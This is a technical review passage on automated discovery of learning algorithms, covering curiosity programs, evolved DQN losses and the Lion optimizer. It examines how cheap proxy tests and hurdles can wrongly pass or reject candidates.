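The result is even weaker evidence about false rejections. Nobody ran the other 24,000 tested programs, or the 26,000 that the search never tested, in the harder environments, so they may include many that would have done well there. The 2,000 include many programs with mediocre grid-world scores, and the plot shows how those did. This partially checks for near misses, but not for good programs with low grid-world scores.

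Running only two trials per program also makes the scores noisy. Acrobot scores cluster around a good value and a bad value, so a program with one good trial and one bad trial gets an average in the middle. Alet and colleagues attribute a large group of programs scoring around −300 to this effect. A program that succeeds in 70 per cent of its runs would land in that group 42 per cent of the time.

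Lunar lander was not a fully held-out task, because the team had developed the combining rule on it. They developed the rule with an RND-like program, the best of an earlier set of 16,000, so it may also suit some curiosity programs better than others. A good program that it doesn't suit could score badly.

On ant and hopper, the team compared the top 16 with three published methods and four weak baselines that pay a constant or random reward. The ranges extend one standard deviation either side of the group's mean reward:

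| Group | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Weak baselines | −95.3 to −39.9 | 318.5 to 525.0 |
| Top 16 from the grid world | 67.5 to 80.0 | 589.2 to 650.6 |
| Published methods | 67.4 to 98.8 | 627.7 to 692.6 |

The 16 discovered programs clearly beat the baselines, which is impressive for programs chosen in 2,500-step runs and tested in runs 200 times as long. Their midpoint is lower than that of the published methods in both environments (74 against 83 on ant, 620 against 660 on hopper). The paper calls the two groups statistically equivalent, but the published group has only six runs per environment, so a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

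### A later test with more runs

Ziki (2024) retested both designs in *Exploring Meta-learned Curiosity Algorithms*, using 30 random seeds per algorithm. In an empty grid world, FAST did about as well as two hand-designed methods, RND and a simplified BYOL-Explore, and the confidence intervals of all the algorithms overlapped.

The results were worse in deep sea, an environment built to test exploration. The agent starts in the top left corner of a 10×10 grid, drops one row per step and chooses left or right. Going right has a small penalty, but the only large reward is in the bottom right corner. An agent that chooses at random reaches it about once in a thousand attempts. Both discovered designs did worse there than the hand-designed methods, and the cycle-consistency algorithm did about as well as an agent with no curiosity.

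If deep sea counts as a target task, both designs are false passes. Ziki attributes their failure mainly to curiosity rewards that rose or levelled off during training instead of fading. A simplified cycle-consistency algorithm, whose reward did fade, beat the agent without curiosity. In a grid world that rewards only visiting new cells, a curiosity reward that never fades does little harm, because the agent has no other goal to pursue.

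The retest used a fixed weighting of the two rewards instead of the rule found on lunar lander, and Ziki warns that the code may contain a bug. The retest is therefore only moderate evidence against the two designs. The lunar-lander rule might not have helped much, because it also relies on the curiosity reward becoming small.

Using more than one search environment might have exposed this weakness. Alet and colleagues say that adding environments would be simple, and that they used only one because the results were already so good. A later search for whole reinforcement-learning rules at Google DeepMind supports using more. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) reports that searching with a more diverse set of environments produced a stronger rule.

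### Is a program that fails an easy test less general?

Alet and colleagues acknowledge that aggressive filtering may lose programs that would do well in complex environments. They reply that "by definition" such programs tend to be less general and robust than ones that succeed everywhere. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The aim is a program that does well in all environments, both simple and complex.
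2. The grid world is one of those environments.
3. A program that the filter rejects does badly in the grid world.
4. So a rejected program is less general than one that does well in all environments.

The conclusion follows, except when a noisy score or early stopping rejects a program that is actually good in the grid world. But it compares rejected programs with ones that succeed everywhere, while the filter keeps any program that succeeds in the grid world, whether or not it succeeds elsewhere. Suppose there are ten environments, and one program does well only in the grid world while another does well in the other nine. The filter keeps the first and rejects the second, although the second is more general by any ordinary measure.

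The argument therefore needs a further empirical premise, that programs which pass the grid world usually do well elsewhere and programs which fail it usually don't. The 90 per cent result supports the first half, but the study has almost no evidence for the second. In a 2019 workshop paper, Alet, Schneider and colleagues had claimed that the search's algorithms would generalise broadly "by construction", but the final paper drops that sentence.

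A program that needs a long run to work well is a harder case for the argument. If a curiosity program's networks have to train for 20,000 steps before its rewards become useful, the program will look worthless in a 2,500-step grid-world run, but on ant the delay takes up only 4 per cent of the run. Such a program might do well in every long environment but fail in all the short ones. It is less general only because it needs time, which doesn't matter to someone whose environments are all long.

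The problem is common in searches for learning algorithms. In the AIhub interview *Bootstrapped meta-learning* (2022), Sebastian Flennerhag describes methods that judge an algorithm on perhaps 1 per cent of the learning process, even though small early changes can have very large effects later. A grid-world run is 0.5 per cent as long as a run on ant.

Still, a method can do well on both short and long tasks. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), the best RND agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. RND also had the highest grid-world score of the three published methods that Alet and colleagues compared. But RND is only one method, and they didn't look for slow starters among the programs they rejected.

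For a user who cares only about one hard task, the first premise is false and generality has no value in itself. Evidence from video games suggests that results on easy and hard tasks can differ. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (2020) cites an analysis in which some exploration methods did about equally well on hard games but significantly worse than simple random exploration on others. Testing on an easy game could therefore rule out a method for a weakness that doesn't matter to this user.

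The user may not lose much, however. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) found simple random exploration competitive even on hard games. Methods also ranked differently on those games than on Montezuma's Revenge, so one hard game isn't necessarily a good proxy for another.

Alet and colleagues argue that even for a user who cares only about the most expensive environment, running the complete search there would be impractical. They estimate that testing tens of thousands of programs in such environments would take decades of GPU time. A rough calculation supports their argument. If running time is proportional to the number of steps, testing a program with two trials on ant takes about an hour of GPU time, so the 13 GPU-days used in the grid-world phase would have been enough for only about 325 programs. If one program in 200 is good on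 ant, as in the grid world, that search would have found one or two good programs.

This is a good argument for filtering, but not for this filter. A user interested only in ant could instead test candidates in short runs on ant, and the study doesn't compare the two methods. The argument also doesn't explain why the team didn't audit the rejected programs. By the same estimate, two lunar-lander trials for each of 1,000 randomly chosen rejects would have taken about three GPU-days.

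## Reinforcement-learning rules that must first balance a pole

Alet and colleagues searched only for an extra reward and kept the agent's learning algorithm fixed, whereas Co-Reyes and colleagues searched for part of that algorithm, the loss function. Co-Reyes and colleagues used CartPole as their hurdle, a simple simulation in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. In one experiment CartPole was the only task, and the search found a loss function without a discount factor, a standard ingredient that limits how much rewards far in the future count.

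### Q-values and the DQN loss

The agents in this search use a neural network to compute a Q-value for each action. The Q-value $Q(s, a)$ is an estimate of the total future reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts well afterwards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but sometimes acts at random to explore.

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 per cent of its full value.

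DQN (deep Q-network), a standard method, improves its Q-values after single steps. When the agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, receives reward $r_t$ and reaches state $s_{t+1}$, DQN computes the target

$$Y_t = r_t + \gamma \max_a Q_{\text{targ}}(s_{t+1}, a)$$

where $Q_{\text{targ}}$ is a slightly older copy of the network. The loss is the squared gap between the current estimate and this target:

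$$L_{\text{DQN}} = \delta^2, \qquad \delta = Q(s_t, a_t) - Y_t$$

Suppose the network's estimate is 50, the reward is 1 and the best Q-value in the next state is 52. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 52 = 52.48, and training moves the estimate up towards it.

A candidate is a formula of up to 20 operations that computes a loss from the states, the action, the reward, $\gamma$ and the outputs of neural networks. Some searches started from random formulas and others from DQN. Each search ran on 300 processors for about three days and evaluated around 20,000 formulas.

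### What the hurdle saves

In CartPole, the agent pushes the cart left or right and earns 1 point for every step that the pole stays up. An episode ends when the pole falls or time runs out. The search used CartPole-v0, which has a limit of 200 steps, while the newer v1 allows 500, according to *Control-Optimized Deep Reinforcement Learning for Artificially Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (2025). Each candidate trains an agent for 400 episodes, and its score is the normalised average training return,

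$$\text{score} = \frac{\bar{R} - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average total reward per episode, and $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest possible totals for one episode. A candidate must score above 0.6 before the search tries it in any harder environment. If the scale runs from 0 to 200, that means keeping the pole up for more than 120 steps on average, including the early episodes when the agent has learned almost nothing.

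By the end of a search, about 70 per cent of proposals duplicated earlier candidates, and the hurdle cut about 40 per cent of the rest. At those rates, out of every 1,000 proposals, 700 were duplicates, 120 failed the hurdle and 180 reached the full evaluation. The duplicate check accounted for about 85 per cent of the evaluations avoided.

The hurdle uses little compute. In a search with three grid worlds, a full evaluation includes 1.5 million steps in those worlds and at most 80,000 in CartPole. A candidate that fails the hurdle uses fewer than 48,000 steps (400 × 120), about 3 per cent of the total, because its episodes end early when the pole falls. The hurdle adds no compute for candidates that pass, since their CartPole score counts towards their total. If compute is proportional to steps, the hurdle gives a speed-up of 1/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.03), or about 1.6. The duplicate check gives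 a speed-up of 3.3, and the two together give about 5.4.

This hurdle is more lenient than those of the Evolved Transformer and AutoML-Zero, so it saves less compute and probably rejects fewer good candidates. In the normal model from earlier, a hurdle that passes the top 60 per cent keeps 95 per cent of candidates at the true 99th percentile when the correlation is 0.5. Even at a correlation of zero, the search would find almost as many such candidates per unit of compute as it would without a hurdle.

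### The missing discount factor

Co-Reyes and colleagues compared two sets of training tasks in searches that started from random formulas. With CartPole and LunarLander, the search rediscovered the DQN loss exactly. With CartPole alone, it found

$$L = \left(Q(s_t, a_t) - \left(r_t + \max_a Q_{\text{targ}}(s_{t+1}, a)\right)\right)^2$$

This is the DQN loss without $\gamma$, which is the same as setting $\gamma$ to 1. Both searches reached the maximum score on their own tasks, so the CartPole scores did not reveal that $\gamma$ was missing.

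For an agent that earns 1 point per step for $n$ steps, the total is $n$ without a discount and $(1 - \gamma^n)/(1 - \gamma)$ with one:

| Steps | Total without a discount | Total with $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (CartPole) | 200 | 87 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Endless | No limit | 100 |

In an endless task, a correct undiscounted Q-value would have to satisfy $Q = 1 + Q$, which has no solution. Each update of the target network to match the current one raises the target by 1, so training never converges. With the discount, the equation is $Q = 1 + 0.99Q$, whose solution is 100.

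Growing values also make it harder to choose between actions. Suppose one action is better than another by 2 points and the network's estimates are off by 1 per cent. When the values are around 100, the error is about 1 point and the agent can still tell which action is better, but at around 10,000 the error is about 100 points and can easily hide the difference.

In CartPole, the time limit does the work of a discount. The agent can't see a clock, so a well-balanced pole looks the same at step 10 as at step 190. Treat "balanced" as a single state. Of the 200 steps in a perfect episode, 199 lead back to that state and one ends the episode, so its value satisfies

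$$Q = 1 + \frac{199}{200}\,Q$$

and equals 200. An endless task with a discount factor of 0.995 has the same equation. A search on CartPole alone therefore has little reason to keep $\gamma$, and the formula without it is shorter, which makes it easier to find by random changes.

This explanation assumes that the training code doesn't count rewards after an episode ends. The paper doesn't list an end-of-episode signal among the inputs to the loss, so another part of the code would have to handle it. Learning can depend heavily on that signal. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) hid it from A2C, a standard hand-designed method, on a ball-catching game. A2C's normalised score fell from 0.996 to 0.0007, although the game still restarted as before. An artificial signal every 29 steps brought the score back to 0.992.

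Removing the discount would cause a different problem in the grid worlds, where the agent usually earns 1 point for completing the task and nothing before that. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a goal 10 steps away is worth 0.914 and one 12 steps away is worth 0.895, so the agent prefers the shorter route. Without a discount, both are worth 1 and the agent has no incentive to take the shorter route.

These are predictions, because the paper reports no test of the undiscounted rule outside CartPole. It also doesn't report how many of the repeated runs dropped the discount. The comparison does show that CartPole alone isn't enough to distinguish the two rules, which is probably why Co-Reyes and colleagues concluded that the training environments' range of difficulty is important.

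That search scored rules only on CartPole, so the undiscounted rule is not an example of the hurdle failing. In the usual setup, the rule would pass the hurdle and then be evaluated on other, harder tasks, where its faults could lower its score.

### Good rules that could fail on CartPole

A rule that learns slowly has very little time to pass the test. Suppose the pole falls after 20 steps in each of the first $n$ episodes, and the agent balances it perfectly from then on. The average length is then $200 - 0.45n$ steps, which is above 120 only if $n$ is 177 or less. After 177 such episodes, the agent has had about 3,500 steps of experience, compared with 500,000 in each grid world. The test is especially strict for slow learners because it counts episodes rather than steps, and episodes are short until the agent learns to balance the pole.

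Some useful rules learn slowly. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) describes a rule, discovered by a different method, that almost always failed on Acrobot after 500,000 steps of training. After 4 million steps, four of five agents had learned to reach the goal. An early cutoff on Acrobot would have rejected this rule.

A rule could also fail because it needed a learning rate other than 0.0001, the rate used for every candidate. All candidates were trained with the Adam optimizer, which largely cancels any constant factor in the loss, so evolution could not correct the rate by multiplying the loss by 10. Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, warn that testing a learning rule with fixed settings can make it look much worse than it is. They tuned the settings of their best rules only after the search ended, so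 the search could still have discarded a good rule because its settings were unsuitable.

Their search had no CartPole hurdle. It trained every candidate in five environments with five random seeds each, and scored it by its best result at any point in training, so a slow start did not lower the score. This takes a lot of compute. One generation, with 24 new candidates per population, took about 30 hours on four GPUs.

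CartPole is less useful for judging rules that help only when rewards are rare. It gives a reward at every step, so it doesn't test how well a rule learns from a single distant success. A rule that does this well could still pass if it also handles frequent rewards reasonably well. But a rule that learned only from unusual rewards would learn nothing in CartPole, where every reward is 1, and would fail the hurdle even if it did well in a maze.

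Co-Reyes and colleagues don't report a search without the hurdle or a full evaluation of the rejected candidates, so nobody knows how many such rules the hurdle removed. The argument that a rule isn't general if it can't balance a pole has the same gap as Alet and colleagues' argument about the grid world.

### DQNReg and DQNClipped

The best evidence in favour of simple search tasks is a loss function called DQNReg:

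$$L_{\text{DQNReg}} = 0.1\,Q(s_t, a_t) + \delta^2$$

The search that found DQNReg started from DQN and used CartPole and three small grid worlds as training environments. In the grid worlds, the agent had to unlock a door with a key, pick up an object behind a locked door or avoid moving obstacles. DQNReg matched or beat DQN and double DQN, a variant that reduces overestimation, on almost all the training and test environments, with 10 random seeds for each. In three unseen grid worlds, it solved tasks in which the other methods earned no reward.

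It also worked on four Atari video games, with images as input instead of short lists of numbers:

| Game | DQNReg | DQN | Double DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 2,390.4 | 1,364.5 | 734.7 | 2,097.5 |
| Bowling | 80.5 | 50.4 | 68.1 | 40.1 |
| Boxing | 100.0 | 88.0 | 91.6 | 94.6 |
| Road Runner | 65,516 | 39,544 | 44,127 | 35,466 |

The figures for DQN, double DQN and PPO (another standard method) come from other papers, so differences in code or procedure may explain part of the gap. The DQNReg figures come from the best snapshot during training. Four games are also a small sample, but it is impressive that a rule chosen on pole balancing and tiny mazes works on them at all.

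DQNReg's Q-values stay well below the true values and don't converge to them. A little algebra shows why. The gradient of the DQNReg loss with respect to $Q$ is $0.1 + 2\delta$, which is also the gradient of

$$\left(Q(s_t, a_t) - \left(r_t - 0.05 + \gamma \max_a Q_{\text{targ}}(s_{t+1}, a)\right)\right)^2$$

DQNReg is therefore DQN with 0.05 subtracted from every reward. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, this lowers the Q-values by up to 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5 in a long task, which is large in a grid world where the total reward is 1. Subtracting the same amount from every action's value doesn't change which action is best, so the agent can still act well.

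Co-Reyes and colleagues attribute the benefit to less overestimation. DQN tends to overestimate action values because the maximum in its target favours actions whose estimates are too high by chance. The subtraction may also help when rewards are rare. Each time the agent tries an action without success, that action's value falls slightly, so untried actions look better and the agent explores more. Co-Reyes and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it would fit the three grid worlds in which only DQNReg earned a reward.

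The constant 0.1 suits rewards of about 1 point. If the agent can end an episode immediately and without penalty by stepping into lava, a goal 20 or more steps away is worth less than the lava under this formula. The lava grid world in the tests was only five cells wide. Like the coupled learning rates in AutoML-Zero, the constant might need to change in other environments, and Co-Reyes and colleagues suggest tuning it. In the search, coefficients of 0.1 and 0.2 scored about 3.9 out of 4, a coefficient of 1 scored 2.8, and plain DQN scored 2.28.

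The top candidates' search scores were too close to rank them. More than 11,000 programs scored within about 0.06 of DQNReg's 3.907. Three of the next four programs were DQNReg with extra terms that have no effect on training. They scored 3.902 to 3.904, so differences of a few thousandths are probably noise. Four of ten repeats of the search reached the top score, and two of those four found DQNReg again.

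DQNClipped came from another search, on LunarLander and two grid worlds. Its formula can be rearranged as

$$L_{\text{DQNClipped}} = Y_t + \max(\delta, \delta^2) + \max(\delta, \gamma m^2)$$

where $m$ is the older network's highest Q-value in the next state. Through the term $\max(\delta, \delta^2)$, a Q-value that is 0.1 too high adds 0.1 to the loss, while one that is 0.1 too low adds only 0.01. This pushes uncertain estimates downwards, mostly early in training. The loss acts like ordinary DQN about 95 per cent of the time. DQNClipped also beat DQN and double DQN on both training and unseen environments.

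Co-Reyes and colleagues chose to present these two rules partly because they did well on the test environments, so those results may be somewhat inflated. DQNReg also had the highest score in its search, so it would have been a natural choice even without the test results.

### Discovery environments since 2021

In *Evolving Pareto-Optimal Actor-Critic Algorithms for Generalizability and Stability* (2022), Garau-Luis, Miao and colleagues, including several researchers from the 2021 study, kept the hurdle but changed the objective. They scored each rule both in one training environment and in variants of it. In one experiment, agents trained to balance a 1-metre pole were tested on poles from 0.1 to 3 metres long without further training. The rule with the best score at 1 metre got 0.871 there and averaged 0.475 across all lengths. Choosing by that score alone would have missed the rule that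 generalised best, which got 0.770 at 1 metre and averaged 0.570 across all lengths.

That experiment tests whether a trained agent copes with change. To test whether a rule can train new agents on other tasks, Garau-Luis and colleagues swapped rules between two simulated robots, an ant and a humanoid. On the ant, a rule evolved there did 15 per cent better than a tuned standard method, while one evolved on the humanoid did 17 per cent worse. The humanoid search had evaluated only a quarter as many candidates, which may explain some of the difference.

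Google DeepMind's DiscoRL project used far more complex environments. Its learning rule is a neural network that determines how agents update their predictions and actions. The program repeatedly adjusts this one network so that agents trained with it earn more reward, rather than testing thousands of separate candidates. The first version, Disco57, was discovered using 57 Atari games, and the second, Disco103, added two sets of more challenging environments. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) report in *disco rl*, the web page for their *Nature* paper, that the discovered rules improved with more numerous, varied and complex discovery environments and with more total experience. The rules also worked in games not used in discovery.

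The Disco103 result supports using a wide range of environments, but at a very different scale. According to Gaspard, discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores, and individual agents trained for 20 to 200 million steps. Nobody could give tens of thousands of separate candidates that much training. The result therefore shows that simple environments can limit what a search like the one in 2021 finds, but not that such a search should drop its hurdle.

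Gaspard applied the DiscoRL method to 16 small artificial games, with random neural networks determining what happens and what earns a reward. On those games, the resulting rule closed 88 to 98 per cent of the gap between random play and DQN, depending on how the games were chosen. It improved on the untrained rule in all six human-designed tasks but stayed below DQN in every one:

| Task | Rule from random games | Disco103 | DQN |
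|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 189 | 441 | 389 |

The comparison can't separate the effect of simple games from that of less training. Disco57 had about 150 times as much experience during discovery, and Gaspard made only one discovery run. Disco103 does worse than DQN on Acrobot and LunarLander, the two easiest tasks, but more than twice as well on Qbert. A hurdle that required DQN's level on either easy task would have rejected it. The agents in the table used small networks and trained for only 4 million steps, which may put Disco103 at a disadvantage.

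More varied discovery environments don't guarantee a rule that is better on every task. In Luo's tests on tasks that never end, Disco103 beat DQN on one (0.94 against 0.77) and lost on another (0.73 against 0.96). Disco103, DQN and A2C were also tested on deep sea, the exploration test with one distant reward. All three solved grids up to 12 rows deep in most runs and became unreliable on deeper ones.

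*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a more direct successor to the 2021 search, shortens the target task instead of using an easier one. A language model rewrites parts of DQN, PPO and SAC (a standard method for robot control). About 230 candidates first train for 50,000 steps with one random seed. Around 18 go on to 200,000 steps with two seeds, and five reach the full million steps with three. In the robot-control searches that Li and colleagues measured, this took 87 GPU-hours, about a fifteenth of the estimated 1,330 needed to test every candidate in full. The final programs improved on their starting points in all 26 combinations of task and method, although some gains were tiny.

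The rank correlation between first-stage and final-stage scores was 0.73. Li and colleagues caution that much of this correlation comes from differences between tasks. If all candidates score high on one task and low on another, pooling the tasks produces a strong correlation even when the early test can't rank candidates within either task. The calculation could include only candidates with scores at every stage, so it probably covers few that failed the first test. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the first stage favours programs that start fast and can discard those that need a long warm-up.

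They also compared the complete system with searches that scored every candidate at a single stage. On four SAC tasks, the complete system averaged 0.784, against 0.728 when all tests were short and 0.700 when all were full length. The single-stage searches also lacked other parts of the system, so the staged tests may not explain the whole difference. On the two PPO tasks, full-length testing did better.

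Li and colleagues also tested four of the evolved SAC programs, each on eight robot-control tasks that its own search had not used. Three beat the baseline on six or seven of the tasks. The fourth did so on only two. Li and colleagues attribute this to its schedule, which changed the agent's behaviour after fixed numbers of steps. A full-length run on the original task could not have revealed this weakness, because the step counts suited that task.

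## The Lion optimizer: chosen by a series of larger tests

For each batch of training examples, an optimizer updates a network's weights using the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight went up slightly. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a search at Google that produced an optimizer called Lion. The search tried candidate optimizers on tiny networks, so the team tested the most promising ones on larger tasks before choosing a winner.

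### How Lion differs from AdamW

The usual optimizer for large networks is AdamW. For each weight $\theta$ it keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient $g$ and another, $v$, of the squared gradient. Leaving out some small corrections, one step is

$$m \leftarrow 0.9m + 0.1g, \qquad v \leftarrow 0.999v + 0.001g^2, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}} + \lambda\theta\right)$$

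where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The term $\lambda\theta$, called weight decay, pulls every weight towards zero.

Lion keeps only one running average. Each step has three lines:

1. $c = 0.9m + 0.1g$ mixes the running average with the new gradient.
2. $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta(\text{sign}(c) + \lambda\theta)$ moves every weight by the same amount, up or down, apart from weight decay.
3. $m \leftarrow 0.99m + 0.01g$ updates the running average.

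The new gradient counts for 10 per cent in the first line but only 1 per cent in the third. If $m$ is 0.02 and the new gradient is −0.3, then $c$ is −0.012 and the weight reverses direction, but $m$ falls only to 0.0168. One unusual batch can therefore change the next step without changing the memory much. When Chen's team used the same weighting in both lines, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 80.77 per cent to 79.90 per cent at best, below AdamW's 80.12 per cent.

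AdamW takes small steps when gradients are inconsistent, but Lion does not. Suppose a weight's gradient alternates between 1 and −0.8. The average is 0.1 and the root mean square is 0.91, so AdamW moves the weight by about $0.11\eta$ per step. Lion's $c$ stays positive, so Lion moves it by the full $\eta$. Lion therefore needs a smaller learning rate, usually a tenth to a third of AdamW's in the published settings, and a larger $\lambda$ to compensate.

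Storing one average instead of two saves memory. Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, estimates that each average takes about 4 GB for a model with a billion parameters.

### A search on tiny networks

Each candidate is a short program that receives the weights, the gradient, the learning rate and two memory variables, and returns an update and new values for the memory. It can use more than 40 mathematical functions. The 1,000 programs in the population all started as AdamW, because good programs are so rare that the best of two million random ones was much worse than AdamW.

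Each search ran on 100 TPU chips for about 72 hours and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. Most duplicated earlier ones, so the search only had to evaluate 20,000 to 30,000. Together, the searches took about 3,000 chip-days.

Each evaluation took up to 20 minutes on one chip. The vision proxy task trained a three-layer network on a tenth of ImageNet, using 64×64-pixel images, for 30,000 steps. The language proxy task trained a two-layer Transformer for 20,000 steps. The table compares this Transformer with the largest language model the team later trained from scratch. The proxy's parameter count is an estimate based on its published dimensions. A token is a word or part of a word.

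| | Language proxy task | Largest language model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about 0.8 million | 7.5 billion |
| Layers | 2 | 32 |
| Context length (tokens) | 32 | about 1,000 |
| Tokens per batch | 2,048 | 3 million |
| Tokens in total | 41 million | 300 billion |

Chen and colleagues put the gap between proxy and target tasks at more than 10,000-fold, with some target tasks taking days on 512 newer chips. They describe no hurdle within the search. The search ran every new program through the whole proxy test and used the score as its objective, so it could exploit any flaw in the test.

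### Meta-overfitting

To see whether improvements on the proxy carried over, the team also tested programs from its searches on larger tasks. It plots results from two searches, using a task about 500 times larger than the proxy. In both, the score on the larger task rose for a while and then fell, even as the score on the proxy kept rising. The fall began about 15 per cent of the way through one search and about 90 per cent of the way through the other, which reached a higher peak. In a 72-hour search, those points would come after roughly 11 and 65 hours.

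Of 50 searches, about half began to meta-overfit early, and the rest did so at widely varying later points. On average, searches that began to meta-overfit later found programs with better peak scores on the larger task. This is partly expected, since a score that rises for longer will usually reach a higher peak. The pattern is still useful because it suggests running many searches and keeping programs from those that continue to improve on the larger task.

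In Igel's experiment with evolved classifiers, drawing new evaluation data for every generation removed the overfitting. New data probably wouldn't be enough here, because the larger task also differs from the proxy in model size and training length. Using the larger task as the search objective would take far too much compute. If the larger task needs 500 times the compute of the proxy, one evaluation takes about 7 chip-days, and 43 evaluations would use as much compute as an entire search.

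Chen and his co-authors don't publish a program from their own searches that won on the proxy and then lost at scale. The nearest examples are PowerSign and AddSign, two optimizers from an automated search in 2017. Chen's team tuned their learning rates and weight decay thoroughly and used them to train an 87-million-parameter image classifier on ImageNet. The classifier reached 78.95 per cent accuracy with PowerSign and 78.50 with AddSign, compared with 80.12 with AdamW and 80.77 with Lion. The team says this fits earlier observations that automatically discovered optimizers do poorly on realistic tasks.

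### Funnel selection

The team chose among the discovered programs by a procedure it calls funnel selection. Its example has three tasks:

1. Collect the programs that scored well on the proxy, task A.
2. Test them on task B, which is 10 times larger because it has a bigger model and more training steps.
3. Test only those that beat the baseline optimizer on B on task C, which is 100 times larger than A.

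If compute grows in proportion, a test takes up to 20 minutes on A, just over 3 hours on B and 33 hours on C. The paper does not report how many programs entered or survived each stage. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 enter and 100 beat the baseline on B. Stages B and C then take 139 chip-days each, or 278 in total, while testing all 1,000 on C would take 1,389. The saving is fivefold by the speed-up formula for hurdles.

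The funnel removes false passes because a program that works well only on a two-layer network will probably do worse than the baseline on task B or C. Some false passes can remain, since task C is still at least 100 times smaller than the target tasks.

But the funnel can't recover a good program that was wrongly rejected, because a program that scores badly on a smaller test never reaches the larger ones. Each stage can also wrongly reject a program whose advantage appears only with larger models than that stage uses.

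Optimizers that need large batches were especially at risk of being discarded. The proxy tasks used batches of 64 examples, and the description of tasks B and C mentions larger models and more steps but not larger batches. When the team trained an image classifier with different batch sizes, AdamW did best at 256 and Lion at 4,096. Lion still did well enough at 64 to pass the search's tests. An optimizer with the same strengths but a greater need for large batches could have done worse than AdamW on task A and been discarded.

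Testing 100 randomly chosen low scorers on task B would have given a rough rate of false rejection at that scale. It would have taken only about 14 chip-days, less than half a per cent of the total.

### From the selected program to Lion

The researchers simplified the program that passed the larger tests to produce Lion. An automatic check first removed the statements that had no effect on the output. The researchers then removed a hyperbolic cosine, because the next step overwrote its result. They also removed an arcsine and a limit on the gradient's size, which made no difference to quality. Three more lines computed $m/\sqrt{m^2}$, which is the sign of $m$.

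They also rounded the constants, which changed the algorithm more than it may seem. The selected program first computed $m = 0.1g + 0.9v$, with $v$ as its memory, and then updated the memory to $v = 1.109m - 0.109g$. Combining the two lines gives

$$v \leftarrow 0.998v + 0.002g$$

Changing 1.109 to 1.1 gives $0.99v + 0.01g$, which is Lion's third line. This shortens the averaging window from roughly 560 steps to 100. Lion as published is therefore partly the researchers' own design.

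Simplifying the program this way also reduces the risk of hyperparameter coupling, which made some AutoML-Zero programs fail on larger inputs. Lion's learning rate and weight decay are ordinary constants, which the team tuned for each target task.

### Gains and limits in the original study

Lion's clearest gains were on image tasks. The baseline in the table is AdamW for the first three rows and Adafactor, a related optimizer that uses less memory, for the last two.

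| Network and training | Baseline accuracy on ImageNet | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (a Transformer) | 75.48% | 77.44% |
| ViT-B/16 with strong data augmentation | 80.12% | 80.77% |
| ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) | 76.34% | 76.45% |
| ViT-G/14, pre-trained on three billion images | 90.45% | 90.71% |
| BASIC-L, trained on images and captions, without ImageNet examples | 85.7% | 88.3% |

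Lion also matched AdamW's final quality on an image-generating model in 2.3 times fewer steps. The widely repeated figure of up to five times less pre-training compute comes from comparing a smaller network trained with Lion to a larger one trained with AdamW.

The language results are less consistent. On a collection of books, a 731-million-parameter model trained twice as fast with Lion. But models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters, trained on a much larger dataset, reached the same perplexity with Lion as with Adafactor. The models trained with Lion did slightly better on test questions, though their lead on text-generation tasks shrank from 1.0 points at 1.1 billion parameters to 0.6 at 7.5 billion. Chen and colleagues say perplexity is arguably the more reliable measure.

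Lion's developers acknowledge that its gains are small when the model is a convolutional network, when data augmentation is strong, or when the dataset is very large and high-quality, and that it is probably no better than AdamW with batches under 64. Most of this may be because Lion acts as a regulariser, reducing overfitting. The ViT-B/16 trained with Lion had a higher training error than the one trained with AdamW but was two percentage points more accurate on new images. The vision proxy task would have favoured such an optimizer because it repeated the same 128,000 or so images about 15 times. The developers note that proxy tasks with less data tend to produce algorithms with better regularisation. The large gain on BASIC-L, which was trained on 6.6 billion image-text pairs, doesn't fit this explanation well.

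### Independent tests on language models

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared Lion with AdamW and nine other optimizers. They tuned each one by changing a single setting at a time until no change helped noticeably. They measured speed by the number of tokens needed to reach a given loss, so an optimizer that needs 10 billion tokens where AdamW would need 14 billion has a speed-up of 1.4. In models of 130 to 520 million parameters, Lion was at most 5 per cent slower than AdamW and sometimes slightly faster, but its disadvantage widened as models grew.

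In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained about 2,900 models. At 124 million parameters, Lion did poorly with batches of 16,000 tokens but much better with batches of 131,000 or more. It beat AdamW when the learning rate rose gradually over the first 8,000 or 32,000 steps instead of the usual 2,000. At 720 million parameters, Lion scaled poorly even with batches of a million tokens.

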